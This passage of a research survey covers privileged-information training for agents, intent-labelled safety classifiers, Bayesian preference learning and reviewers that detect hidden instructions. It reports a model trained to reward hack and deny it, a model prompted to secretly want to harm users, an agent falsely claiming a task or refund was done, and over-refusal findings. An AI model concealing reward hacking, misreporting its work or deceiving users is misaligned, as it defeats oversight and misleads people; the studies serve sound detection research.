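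Penaloza and colleagues also tested the agents trained on retail tasks on seven sets of questions that require a search tool. Plain reinforcement learning had made the models worse at these questions than they were before training. With the 8B model, π-Distill at α = 0 or 0.5 and on-policy self-distillation did significantly better than full reasoning. With the 4B model, full reasoning was consistently best, and on-policy self-distillation substantially hurt performance. The researchers suggest that smaller models need explicit reasoning to copy more than stronger models do, while stronger models benefit from working out their own.

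### Usefulness and distance

Before training, a developer can measure two properties of the privileged information. Its usefulness is the untrained model's score on the training tasks with the information minus its score without it. Its distance is the KL divergence between the model's behaviour with the information and without it. Penaloza and colleagues compared both measures with the final results of π-Distill and found that the best kind of information depended on α.

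Training only the student (α = 0) works best when the privileged information is useful and the distance is small. On τ-Bench, the bare list of function names gave the best results. On Travel Planner, some forms of information initially made the 8B model worse, and student-only training could recover from this only when the distance was small.

Training the teacher (α = 1) can make up for a poor start, because the teacher learns to use the information. Large distances still tend to lower the final score, but very small ones can lower it too. When the teacher had only function names on τ-Bench, the distance fell almost to zero early in training, even without the penalty. The teacher had learned to ignore its information, and the result was worse than plain reinforcement learning. Training both roles was the most reliable choice, coming last in only one of 16 comparisons.

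A related collapse can occur when a model is self-distilled over several rounds, with each student becoming the next teacher. *ReSAIL* (2026) penalises changes in how the model behaves when it has the privileged information. Penalising changes in how it behaves without that information would not directly protect the model's ability to use the information.

In on-policy self-distillation, by contrast, the most detailed information, calls with arguments, usually worked best despite its distance. This is probably because the student makes its own attempts, so a large distance means a stronger correction rather than an example the student would never have written. But the correction can be too strong. On retail tasks, calls with arguments were useful to the 8B model but had the largest distance and gave the worst result.

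### When the two measures mislead

These observations came from a few configurations that differed in several ways at once. Zou, Penaloza and colleagues (2026) tested the measures more thoroughly in *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation*, though not for π-Distill. They trained three models without a task reward, using 16 kinds of privileged information. The tasks were household chores in a text game (ALFWorld), programming with simulated apps (AppWorld) and a newer version of the retail tasks.

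Usefulness did not reliably predict the trained student's score. The rank correlation between the two was 0.81 to 0.96 on AppWorld, but −0.56 for one model on ALFWorld. To show why, Zou and colleagues changed ALFWorld so that finishing a chore revealed a key, and only submitting the right key counted as success. The untrained model succeeded 98.1% of the time with the key in its prompt, but training on this information taught the student nothing. Training on a log of the correct actions that ended in a wrong key worked about as well as training on one with the right key, although the wrong-key log's usefulness was 25 points lower.

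Information can also look less useful than it is. When the log included the result of each action, the informed model often began by copying the last action in the log, such as putting a pepper shaker on the counter before picking it up. It did this in 52% to 97% of attempts, compared with at most 1% when it had only a list of actions. The list therefore usually looked more useful than the log with results, but students trained with it did worse.

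The table shows how much students gained from DeepSeek-style action logs and from fuller ones, written by another strong model, GLM-5.2. Both students have 4 billion parameters, and "thinking" means that the model was trained to reason at length. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

| Information in the log | ALFWorld: standard | ALFWorld: thinking | Retail: standard | Retail: thinking |
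|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 10.4 | 47.0 | 36.7 | 62.6 |
| Actions | 71.7 | 78.8 | 44.2 | 61.9 |
| Actions and reasoning | 84.0 | 90.1 | 51.6 | 59.0 |
| Actions and results | 86.9 | 92.1 | 44.5 | 46.9 |
| All three | 87.9 | 91.0 | 49.1 | 51.5 |

Actions alone provide most of the improvement on ALFWorld, which supports the premise of π-Distill, but hiding the rest still lowers performance. On the retail tasks, the thinking model already did well, and none of these logs helped it. With the fullest log in its prompt, it finished 33% of conversations without using a tool. In one of these, it told the customer that an exchange had gone through and quoted a refund from the log.

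Distance predicted the results better than usefulness did. Its correlation with the results was between 0.65 and 0.95 in eight of nine combinations of model and task, and −0.84 in the ninth, the thinking model on retail. Distance also does not distinguish good changes from bad ones. A log of the student's own failed attempt moved the teacher about as far as a log of a successful one, but was much worse for training.

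*Train Ahead, Distill Back* (2026) shows that it matters where in the output the privileged information changes the teacher's predictions. When the teacher saw only the final answer, its predictions changed most at the answer and least during the reasoning, and its students scored 18.98. When the teacher instead saw a correct attempt by the student, the students scored 27.50.

Zou and colleagues propose measuring the distance at the student's mistakes. Another model marks the steps where a failed attempt went wrong. They then measure how strongly the informed teacher discourages the student's words at those steps, and subtract the average at the same point in other attempts at the task. The correlation between this measure and the final score was positive in all nine combinations but ranged from 0.10 to 0.94. Choosing logs by this measure beat random choice when the pool mixed successes with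 failures, but not when all the logs were successes from one strong model.

### Acting on information that is no longer there

Penaloza and colleagues instructed the π-Distill teacher in its prompts not to mention its secret information, but it mentioned it increasingly often as training progressed. They measured this by searching its attempts for words such as "hint" and "secret". Penalising these words reduced the mentions slightly and did not affect the score. When they tested the student without the information, its mentions did not increase, unlike those of the student described earlier that cited a reference solution it had not seen.

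A word search cannot detect leakage in an agent's actions. In *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice*, Su, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe an agent whose teacher had instructions for finding the most frequently recommended artist in a music app. After on-policy self-distillation, the agent worked as quickly as its teacher but searched the playlists instead of the recommendations. It declared the task finished before calculating anything and submitted a variable it had never defined.

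Su and colleagues found that such training could make an agent worse. On AppWorld, a benchmark both groups used, Zou and colleagues' standard 4B model improved from 7.8% to 29.9%. The two groups used different information and training settings, so it is unclear why their results differ. Adding a task reward seems to help. With 99% of the weight on reinforcement learning and 1% on self-distillation, Zou and colleagues' model scored 95.1% on ALFWorld, compared with 85.0% for reinforcement learning alone.

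Su and colleagues' alternative is close to π-Distill at α = 1, but without the penalty that ties the teacher to the student. When the agent fails most attempts at a task, another model writes a short instruction. The agent tries again with the instruction in its prompt, and the instruction stays there when ordinary reinforcement learning updates the agent. Average scores were 7% to 58% higher, in relative terms, than with plain reinforcement learning.

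Their analysis helps explain why training an informed teacher improves an uninformed student. Let G_I be the direction in which the weights must change to make a successful attempt more likely with the instruction, and G_0 the direction without it. After a small training step of size η on an attempt with advantage A (how far its reward exceeds the average),

change in the student's log-probability of the attempt ≈ η A ⟨G_0, G_I⟩

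The student benefits if the two directions are similar, which makes the product ⟨G_0, G_I⟩ positive. They are similar at turns where the agent would have done the same thing without the instruction, such as correcting a date format, and nearly unrelated at turns where the instruction determined the action. In 78% of successful attempts at tasks that the original model could not solve, only one turn depended heavily on the instruction. The instruction gets the agent past an obstacle, but almost all of the predicted benefit to the student came from the ordinary turns around it.

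## Models trained with labels of what the user really wants

The agent in the retail tasks served a simulated customer, and only the simulator was given the customer's goal in advance. A hidden intent label similarly records what a user is really trying to do, and the student never receives it. Developers use these labels to train safety classifiers, which detect harmful requests, and assistants that must infer what users want.

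### Assigned and inferred intent

Developers can get these labels in two ways. They can assign the intent by having a generator choose what a user wants and then write a request from that user. Or they can infer the intent by having people or a model read an existing request and write down what the user seems to want.

Suppose a generator writes a request from a car thief who asks how to open a locked car without the key. An owner who has left the keys inside could send the same words. The assigned label for the thief's request is "theft", which nobody could tell from the text. An annotator who saw only the text would probably label both users' requests "get into one's own car".

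An inferred label depends only on the text and the annotator who read it, so a student that reads the same text carefully enough can recover the label, except where annotators disagree. However, an annotator who also reads later messages in the conversation knows more than a student that sees only the first message. An assigned label can remain uncertain no matter how carefully the student reads, as with the spreadsheet request. The same distinction applies to a model's own hidden aims, which the next section covers.

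### Intent inferred from the prompt

Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, tested whether inferred intent improves safety classifiers. Their dataset, AIMS, contains 1,275 prompts from the existing WildGuardMix collection. They chose difficult prompts, to which three classifiers gave an average probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. About 70% are adversarial, such as harmful requests wrapped in a story.

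Six university students read the prompts, described each user's intent in one sentence and judged whether the prompt was harmful. In one prompt, the user asks a fictional sharpshooter called "Raven" how to hit targets in the video game PUBG. The annotator wrote that the user wanted tips on aiming in the game, and marked the prompt as safe. Annotators were told not to assume motives the text didn't support, so their labels should contain no information that a careful reader couldn't get from the prompt.

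Careful readers often disagreed. On the 225 prompts that several people labelled, their agreement about harm had a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their judgements also differed from WildGuardMix's original labels on 27.5% of prompts. The labels therefore partly reflect the annotator's own reading, which a student cannot predict from the prompt.

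Ferrao and colleagues first used the labels for distillation. A teacher model received each prompt with the correct harm label and wrote reasoning to justify the label. In one condition, the reasoning did not state the user's intent. In another, the teacher inferred the intent, and in a third, it received the annotator's description of it. The student models then learned to produce the reasoning, the intent (if any) and the harm label from the prompt alone.

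The four teachers and three students made 12 pairs. A condition with intent gave the best result in nine of them, and in six of those nine the intent came from the annotator. This is weaker evidence for intent than it seems, because two of the three conditions included it. Even if intent made no difference, one of those two would come first in eight of the 12 pairs on average.

A more informative comparison used the same teacher and student throughout. It measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the classifier catches most harmful prompts and raises few false alarms. The student scored 0.800 with WildGuardMix's harm labels, 0.811 with the new harm labels and 0.822 when the teacher also had the annotators' intents. The new labels and the intents each added 0.011, a small gain given that the margin of error on a similar score in the same study was also about 0.011.

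Ferrao and colleagues then gave the intents to a grader instead. They trained a model with GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning described earlier, and multiplied four scores to get the reward:

R = R_format × R_label × R_length × R_intent

An attempt with the wrong harm label receives no reward. To compute the last factor, another model compares the intent the student wrote with the annotator's. The table shows average F1 scores over five safety benchmarks.

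| Model | Training | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 0.749 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuned on intents and harm labels | 0.792 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reward for format and harm label only | 0.818 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reward for intent as well | 0.836 |
| Gemma-3-12B | None | 0.802 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Best distilled model, with annotators' intents | 0.822 |

Both versions trained with a reward had to state an intent before giving the harm label, so the rise from 0.818 to 0.836 comes from checking the stated intent and its length, not from stating one. The best distilled model (0.822) used a different base model and a different method. But the model that scored 0.836 is smaller and started from a lower score, so the choice of base model does not explain its lead.

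On a sample of 100 intents, the grader and an expert agreed about whether an intent misrepresented the user in 74% of cases, while two human raters agreed in 80%.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trained the model to prefer the annotator's intent and label to incorrect ones it had generated itself, gave less reliable gains. The best run scored 0.812, but the same version averaged 0.795 over ten sets of generated alternatives, hardly better than the 0.792 from fine-tuning alone.

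The fine-tuned model's errors suggest why checking the intent helps. On AIMS and a related test, about two thirds of its errors were harmful prompts that it called safe, often because the intent it wrote repeated the prompt's cover story. On real conversations from the ToxicChat benchmark, it also labeled many harmless requests as harmful because they contained alarming words. In some of these cases, it described the user's goal correctly but still gave the wrong label.

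### Assigned intent and the evidence filter

Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, a paper from Microsoft, fixed the labels before any text existed. Their dataset tests whether a classifier can tell how a request relates to the job that a company gave its AI agent. It has four labels:

- **Benign:** the request is part of the agent's job.
- **Out-of-scope:** the user asks in good faith for something outside that job.
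- **Abusive:** the user deliberately tries to use the agent for another purpose, without attacking its security.
- **Malicious:** the user, or a document that the agent reads, attempts an attack, such as stealing data.

A user can ask for the same thing in an out-of-scope request or an abusive one, so the right label depends partly on the user's state of mind.

A program chose the agent, action, label and difficulty for each of 1,000 samples, 250 per label. A language model then wrote the company's policies, the agent's configuration and the conversation to match. A different model rated each sample twice on five criteria, including whether the text supported the label. Copty and colleagues kept a sample only if both ratings were at least 4 out of 5 on every criterion. When the evidence for a label was too weak, they discarded the sample instead of relabeling it, which would have replaced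 an assigned label with an inferred one.

| Label | Written | Kept | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 250 | 237 | 5% |
| Out-of-scope | 250 | 239 | 4% |
| Abusive | 250 | 226 | 10% |
| Malicious | 250 | 185 | 26% |

The judge rejected 102 samples, and automatic checks of structure and content removed 11 more. The researchers reviewed 100 of the remaining 887 by hand and found 98 correctly labelled.

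A model told to write an attack sometimes writes an ordinary request instead. The filter corrects these errors, because a classifier trained on ordinary requests labeled "malicious" would learn to classify such requests as attacks.

But the filter cannot distinguish a badly written attack from a realistic, well-hidden one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 honest users and 40 attackers each send a request that looks the same. A good classifier should give each request a one-in-six probability of coming from an attacker. A filter that requires evidence for the label removes the attackers' 40 requests. If it keeps the honest requests, every request of this kind left in the data is safe. If it removes those too, the classifier never sees a request of this kind. In both cases, a student trained on the data learns that the text always reveals the user's intent, so it has no reason to ask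 a question or express doubt.

The heavy loss of malicious samples is consistent with this concern but does not prove it, because those samples also had to match an assigned attack technique, which gave them another way to fail. The manual review cannot confirm the concern or rule it out, because it covered only samples that had passed.

The filter also has a weakness because the judge knew the assigned label, which makes it easier to find evidence for that label. Copty and colleagues gave another model, used as a classifier, the same policies, configuration and conversations without the labels. Its F1 score, averaged over the four labels, was 45%, although the judge had accepted the evidence in every sample. The score rose to 79% when a structured summary of the agent's purpose, tools and limits replaced the original documents. The summary comes from those documents, so the classifier already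 had most of the necessary facts but failed to use them. The remaining errors may be further failures of this kind, or cases in which only a reader who knew the label would find the evidence convincing.

Copty and colleagues used their samples to test classifiers, where clear labels are helpful. A developer who wants training data with real ambiguity could write one request that fits several intents and include copies of it labeled with each intent, in realistic proportions.

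### Learning preferences from a user's choices

Unlike a safety classifier, which usually has to decide after one request, an assistant that serves the same user repeatedly can learn what that user wants. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training a model to do this, one with a teacher that knows the user's preferences and one with a teacher that has to infer them.

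Their assistant recommends flights over five rounds. In each round it picks one of three flights and then learns which one the user prefers. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and each of the 624 possible simulated users has strong, weak or no preferences about these four features. After each round, the researchers tested the assistant on 100 new sets of three flights, without telling it which flight the user preferred in each.

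The first teacher, the oracle, knows the preferences and always recommends the right flight. The second, the Bayesian assistant, is a program that sees only what the student sees. It starts by treating all 624 users as equally likely. After each choice, it updates the probability of every possible set of preferences θ by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | all choices so far) ∝ P(latest choice | θ) × P(θ | earlier choices)

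For example, if the user picks a flight that is both the cheapest and the shortest, the program still treats price and duration as possible reasons. Its accuracy rises from 58% after one round to 81% after five.

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned three models on ten conversations per user from each teacher. The table shows accuracy in percent after the first and fifth rounds. Guessing would score 33%.

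| Model | Untrained | Taught by the oracle | Taught by the Bayesian assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 → 37 | 50 → 61 | 57 → 76 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36 → 38 | 48 → 62 | 57 → 75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 → 37 | 43 → 53 | 55 → 68 |

The teacher that made mistakes produced better students than the teacher that was always right. The cause differs from the cause of failure in the spreadsheet example, where the student needed an action that its teacher never took. The flight assistant gets feedback without asking for it, so a student that perfectly learned the oracle's average behaviour could in principle make the best possible choice by picking the flight that the oracle recommends most often after a given history.

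A likely explanation is that the oracle's recommendations are noisy. In the early rounds, they depend on preferences that cannot yet be inferred from the history, so they look almost random, and the student needs many examples to learn their average. The Bayesian assistant already averages over the possible preferences, so its recommendation depends only on the history. Soft labels helped the classifiers at Taobao for a similar reason. If this explanation is right, students trained on the oracle's recommendations should catch up as the training data grow.

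The Bayesian assistant has a complete list of the possible users and a rule for updating its beliefs, but no privileged facts. Few real tasks come with such a list, so it matters whether the skill its students learn carries over to other tasks. On hotel recommendations, its students scored between 59% and 66% after five rounds, compared with 48% to 56% for the oracle's students. On a shopping task with real products, for which a Bayesian assistant would be hard to build, its students scored 69% to 73% and the oracle's scored 61% to 66%. In both tasks, the model still picks from a list and then learns the user's choice.

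A follow-up by Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, examined what the two kinds of student had learned, using the Gemma models. The Bayesian assistant's student made the same recommendation as the Bayesian assistant 84% of the time, and the oracle's student did so 69% of the time. When the Bayesian assistant's student disagreed with its teacher, it usually leaned towards the teacher's second choice, to which it gave an average probability of 52%, compared with 17% for the last choice. The oracle's student gave these choices 48% and 26%.

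Tsvilodub and colleagues also trained simple linear functions to read each model's beliefs about the user from its internal activity. The Bayesian assistant's student had more accurate beliefs, and its recommendations were about as good as those beliefs allowed. The oracle's student had less accurate beliefs and did not make full use of them. When the researchers copied the better beliefs into it, its recommendations improved but were still worse than the other student's. Training on correct answers therefore left it worse both at inferring the user's preferences and at acting on what it had inferred.

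### Learning what to ask

In the flight task, the user reveals a preference after every round whatever the assistant does. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, by Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), adds the choice of question. The teacher is again a program that keeps probabilities for the hidden facts. It asks the question a with the highest expected information gain:

gain(a) = H(answer to a) − average over θ of H(answer to a, given θ)

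H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the program's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if it had the hidden facts. If the facts determine the answer, the second term is zero, and the best yes-or-no question is the one whose two answers are closest to equally likely. For the spreadsheet request, asking which task the user meant would gain 0.88 bits of information.

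The student, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, learned to write down the program's beliefs and then ask its question. Li and colleagues tested it on three tasks: identifying hidden logic circuits by testing inputs, recommending a film after ten questions about which of two films the user prefers, and guessing a secret word from feedback on its letters.

| Task | Untrained | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
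| Circuits: all three correct | 0% | 93% | 100% |
| Films: rank of the recommended film (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Words: number of guesses | 32.0 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

For the circuits, copying only the teacher's questions was enough for students to succeed 92% of the time, because the answers supply most of the solution. For the films, students that copied only the questions collected useful information but could not turn it into a good recommendation. They needed the teacher's intermediate beliefs as well as its actions, much as the agents in the previous section benefited from seeing another model's reasoning.

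The choice of questions mattered too. Students did worse when their teacher asked random questions or was a language model with 70 billion parameters. However, a student trained on all but one of the tasks showed little ability on the remaining one. This is consistent with the results of Qiu and colleagues, whose new tasks were much more like the original one.

Open-ended requests are harder, because nobody can list every possible user who might ask for help with a job interview. Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, used language models instead of exact probabilities. Their method, which builds on STaR, has four steps:

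1. GPT-4 receives a task and a description of an invented user, and writes an ideal answer for that user.
2. The student sees only the task. It asks questions, and another model, playing the user, answers them. The student holds ten such conversations for each combination of task and user.
3. For each combination, the developers keep the conversation s that makes the ideal answer g most likely. They measure this by log p(g | task, s), using the original student's probabilities.
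4. They fine-tune the student on its own questions in that conversation and on an answer that it wrote itself after the conversation. They then repeat the process.

The ideal answer contains privileged information about the user. It is used only to score the questions, so the student never learns to write it. After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained student's answers to the original model's in 72% of comparisons.

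Andukuri and colleagues also trained a student directly on the ideal answers. Its win rate fell below 50% and then returned to 50%, so it ended no better than the untrained model. They attribute this poor result to the student making up personal details, which is a form of leakage. For example, one invented user likes to sail, and the ideal answer to her question about interviews recommends a routine that relaxes her as sailing does. If sailing never came up in the conversation, a student that copies this answer learns to invent such details. A student trained only on questions also got worse, because it forgot how to answer and kept asking.

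The scoring can reward questions that are barely relevant. Asking Zara about her hobbies makes her ideal answer more likely because that answer mentions sailing, even if her hobbies have little to do with the interview. GPT-4 wrote the ideal answers and also judged the results, so it may have favoured answers with the same kind of personal detail. The number of questions in each conversation was random, and there was no penalty for inconveniencing the user, so the student did not learn when a question is worth asking.

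### Simulated users with hidden goals

Andukuri and colleagues' experiment shows how developers can test an assistant when the user's intent matters. They give a simulated user a goal, let the assistant talk to it, and use a grader that has been given the goal to score the result. The assistant sees only the messages. Unlike a recorded conversation, a simulated user can answer any question the assistant asks.

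The score depends on how the simulated user behaves. The student that won 72% of comparisons when the user was simulated by the same model as in training won 65% when a second model simulated the user, and at most 62% when a third did.

Qiu and colleagues also asked 500 real people to state their flight preferences and then choose flights. All the assistants, including the Bayesian one, were much less accurate than with simulated users, because people's choices often did not match their stated preferences. This is a basic problem with records of what real users want. If somebody says that price matters most and then picks an expensive flight, they have supplied two different labels, and it is not obvious which one an assistant should learn from.

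The benefit of training was also smaller with real people. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, a summary of the same work, notes that untrained models often rely on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. Many participants did want cheap flights, so the untrained models did well from the first round but did not improve afterwards. Models trained on the Bayesian assistant's answers still consistently outperformed those trained on the oracle's.

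Training simulated users on real conversations can make them more realistic. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulators on about 130,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, inferred each user's overall goal from the conversation. When the simulator starts a new conversation, it can be assigned one of these inferred goals, which the assistant cannot see.

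The simulator also writes a private evaluation before each reply, including a thought and a rating of the assistant from 1 to 5. Gemini wrote the examples of these evaluations too. Private ratings are useful because users seldom say what they think of an answer. In about 85% of cases, they neither criticised nor praised it.

The ratings are only moderately accurate. Their correlation with Gemini's ratings was between 0.39 and 0.45, depending on the simulator's size, compared with 0.37 to 0.42 for models of the same sizes that had only been told to act like a user. Naous and colleagues report that the trained simulators' ratings also agreed better with those of real people. Using the ratings as the reward for training assistants matched the results of using a separate judge model and took less than half the computing power.

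The private thoughts cover only what a user could notice, such as whether the assistant followed the instructions. This makes them realistic, but a convincing wrong answer could still earn a high rating. A grader that knows both the user's goal and the correct outcome avoids this problem.

### Judging the output instead of the intent

A request could come from either an honest user or a dangerous one, and asking would not help because a dangerous user can lie. In such cases, developers can judge the response instead of the user. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-5.

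OpenAI had trained earlier models to decide whether a request was harmful and then either answer fully or refuse. The paper gives two prompts that ask for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic mixture from a distance. The model o3 fully answered the one that reads like an engineering exercise but refused the other, which is worded more bluntly. Its decision depended on the intent the wording suggested, although the information would have been equally dangerous in both cases.

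Safe-completion training uses a reward that multiplies two scores between 0 and 1:

r = h × s

Here s measures how well the response complies with the safety policy, and h measures how helpful it is. A response can be helpful by doing what the user asked or by offering safe alternatives. The scores below are invented, for a request that might be dangerous:

| Response | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
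| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General explanation with safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| The same with some borderline details | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

The general explanation gets a much higher reward than either extreme, and the grader can assign these rewards without being told who is asking. One limitation, shown in the last row, is that a mild violation can increase the reward if it makes the response more helpful, because the reward is a product.

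Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one with refusals and one with safe completions. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, safe completions improved safety when the user's intent was unclear and left it about the same when the intent was clearly good or bad. In a separate test on illicit behaviour, human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. The reviewers found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

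Unsafe responses also became less dangerous. On prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways, so the training method may account for only part of this difference.

This approach is less helpful to honest users who need dangerous details. In the pyrotechnics example, GPT-5 declined to give the electrical specifications and referred the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data. A licensed professional would get the same response. Stated intent still matters under the policy. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model has to refuse even general information that it would give to anyone else.

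## Reviewers trained on behaviour produced by hidden instructions

Developers can assign an intent to a model as easily as to an invented user. They do this by putting an instruction in the system prompt, the text a model receives before a conversation starts. The instruction might tell the model to flatter the user, mislead them or pursue some other aim. Developers record the instruction with the model's response and use both to train a reviewer, which later has to recognise the behaviour when it has no instruction to read.

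The hidden instruction is an imperfect label because it records what the model was told to do, not what it did. For example, a model told to flatter the author of an excellent essay may write the same praise it would have written without the instruction. Training a reviewer to label that praise as flattery teaches it to wrongly flag honest models.

### Split Personality Training

*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by comparing what a model does with and without the instruction. The reviewer is the model plus an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can switch on and off. The adapter is off while the model answers the user, so training the reviewer cannot change the answers. Developers then switch it on and use a short prompt to get a review of the answer, and the review ends in PASS or FAIL.

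The training data come from four stages:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes a task and two system prompts for it. If the task is to comment on a user's essay, one prompt might tell the model to avoid upsetting the author, while the other only asks it to be helpful.
2. The model does the task under one of the system prompts.
3. Claude reads the responses to both prompts, knowing which prompt produced which, and writes the review that the model should have given.
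4. Claude discards examples that fail a set of quality rules.

Claude is the teacher, and the comparison is its privileged information. If the praise disappears under the neutral prompt, the instruction probably caused it, even if the praise looks sincere. Dietz and colleagues argue that the label writer needs an advantage like this over an outside reader. If Claude saw only the response, the reviewer could match Claude's labels by learning to predict what an outsider would say, without needing to use information inside the model itself.

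Under the rules, an example qualifies only if the model actually misbehaved in its own response, knew it was doing so, and misbehaved in a way the comparison can reliably confirm. The misbehaviour also must not be obvious from the response or the system prompt. The reviewer receives the system prompt during training and could otherwise learn to read the instruction and ignore the response. Copty and colleagues' filter for user intent instead discarded examples whose text contained too little evidence. The rule about awareness is the hardest to apply because Claude cannot observe what the model was thinking.

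If the text does not reveal the misbehaviour, the reviewer must infer the label from other information. It can use the model's internal states, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. These depend on the model's weights as well as the text, and the reviewer has the same weights. Another model reading the same text lacks what this one learned in training.

### A test on a model that conceals reward hacking

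Dietz and colleagues tested the method on an open copy of a model that Anthropic built for auditing exercises. The model is a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained to reward hack (exploit flaws in how its answers are scored) and to deny doing so. For example, it mentions countries' populations in parentheses because it has learned that the scorer rates such answers higher. Anthropic invented these flaws, so an outside reader would not know to look for them. Half of the responses in the test contained such a hack.

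| Reviewer | Bad responses caught (%) | Clean responses passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The concealing model without an adapter | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B reading the same text | 46.1 | 98.3 |
| Adapter trained on ordinary Llama's responses | 96.6 | 95.3 |
| Adapter trained on the concealing model's responses | 96.3 | 95.6 |

None of the training examples contained the invented flaws, and the data for the last reviewer also left out reward hacking and three related topics. The reviews still often described the flaws correctly. When the researchers switched on the adapter in an empty conversation and asked about other languages, the reviewer wrote that it tends to ask German-speaking users for tips. This is the best evidence that the reviewer uses knowledge stored in the model, because the empty conversation contained no clue to that behaviour.

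The 50-point lead over ordinary Llama is weaker evidence, because ordinary Llama lacked both the reviewer training and the knowledge of the flaws. The comparison did not include an ordinary Llama with the same reviewer training, which would have separated the effects of these two differences.

In the tests above, the adapter was on while the reviewer reread the response, which slightly altered the internal states. Dietz and colleagues also tried switching it on only after the response, so that the reviewer had exactly the states the model had while writing. Under the explanation above, this should have made the reviews more accurate, but average accuracy on bad and clean responses fell from 96.0% to 84.8% with ordinary Llama's data and to 87.3% with the concealing model's. They suggest that an active adapter can learn to amplify signs of misbehaviour as it rereads. If so, the reviewer depends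 less on a record of the model's original thinking than on sharing the model's knowledge.

Some of the accuracy also comes from surface cues. In a separate experiment with Gemma-3-12B, the researchers swapped the system prompts, so that biased prompts accompanied unbiased responses and the reverse. Accuracy fell by 9.2 points for a reviewer trained and tested on Gemma's own responses, and by 4.5 points for one trained and tested on responses from another model, Qwen. Gemma had not written the Qwen responses, so it could have no memory of its own reasoning to draw on. The researchers attribute the 4.7-point difference to self-knowledge, so about half of the measured effect came from cues that an outsider could use. This estimate is rough because it assumes that such cues matter equally in both sets of responses.

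Dietz and colleagues trained each version of the 70-billion-parameter reviewer once, tried two to four review prompts with it and reported the best score, which inflates the results. For reviewers trained on the concealing model's responses, the choice of prompt changed accuracy by up to 9 points, too little to explain the lead over ordinary Llama but enough to make small differences between versions meaningless. In other tests, the reviewers were very bad at recognising made-up statistics unless they had been trained on examples, perhaps because a model that makes up a number does not represent the number as false.

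### Evidence that a prompted reader misses

An ordinary model can fail to recognise misbehaviour even when the text contains evidence of it. In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) told Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, that it secretly wanted to harm the user but should act helpfully because it had no opportunity to do harm. The model then answered everyday questions, such as what to do if a cashier gives too much change. Amram removed every answer that a filter flagged as harmful or unusual.

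The reader was the base model, the version of Olmo that has learned to predict text but has not been trained as an assistant. It did not have to give an opinion. Amram used it to calculate how probable each answer x to a question q was after two different descriptions of the assistant:

Λ(x) = log P(x | description A, q) − log P(x | description B, q)

Description A presents the assistant as secretly wanting to harm the user, while description B mentions only that it replies to messages. A high total over several answers is evidence for A. The method needs no training or labelled examples.

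Given 30 answers, the base model distinguished the secretly harmful assistant from an ordinary one with an AUC of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. GPT-4.1 scored 0.48 when asked directly which assistant had written the answers, and the chat model that had written them scored 0.36.

The method needs many answers because each one contains little evidence. In a test with number sequences written by models told to love owls or trains, one sequence gave an AUC of 0.62. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, 30 sequences should give

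Φ( √30 × Φ⁻¹(0.62) ) ≈ 0.95

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The measured value was 0.96.

A Qwen base model, from a different family than Olmo, scored 0.82 on Olmo's secretly harmful answers, so a reader can find this evidence without the writer's weights. This weakens the argument that only a model's internal states can reveal what an ordinary reader misses. But it does not explain how the reviewer trained by Dietz and colleagues could describe invented flaws.

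Amram's method requires a list of possible intentions. With six candidates, it chose the right one 56% of the time after 30 answers, compared with 17% for guessing. A vaguer description, that the assistant had some hidden intention but no opportunity to act on it, still separated the secretly harmful answers from ordinary ones (0.95). But it separated the owl lover's answers from ordinary ones perfectly, although the owl lover had nothing to hide. The description had mostly detected that the model had received a system prompt.

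### From instructed to uninstructed lies

A reviewer that has learned to detect instructions will fail when a model misbehaves without them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives reasons to expect that instructed lies differ from the kind that matters most, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve some aim. In one benchmark prompt, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered as if writing a story, describing the agent's posture and steady voice. The benchmark would count the answer as dishonest, but the model seems to have been playing a role, as an actor does, rather than trying to deceive anyone.

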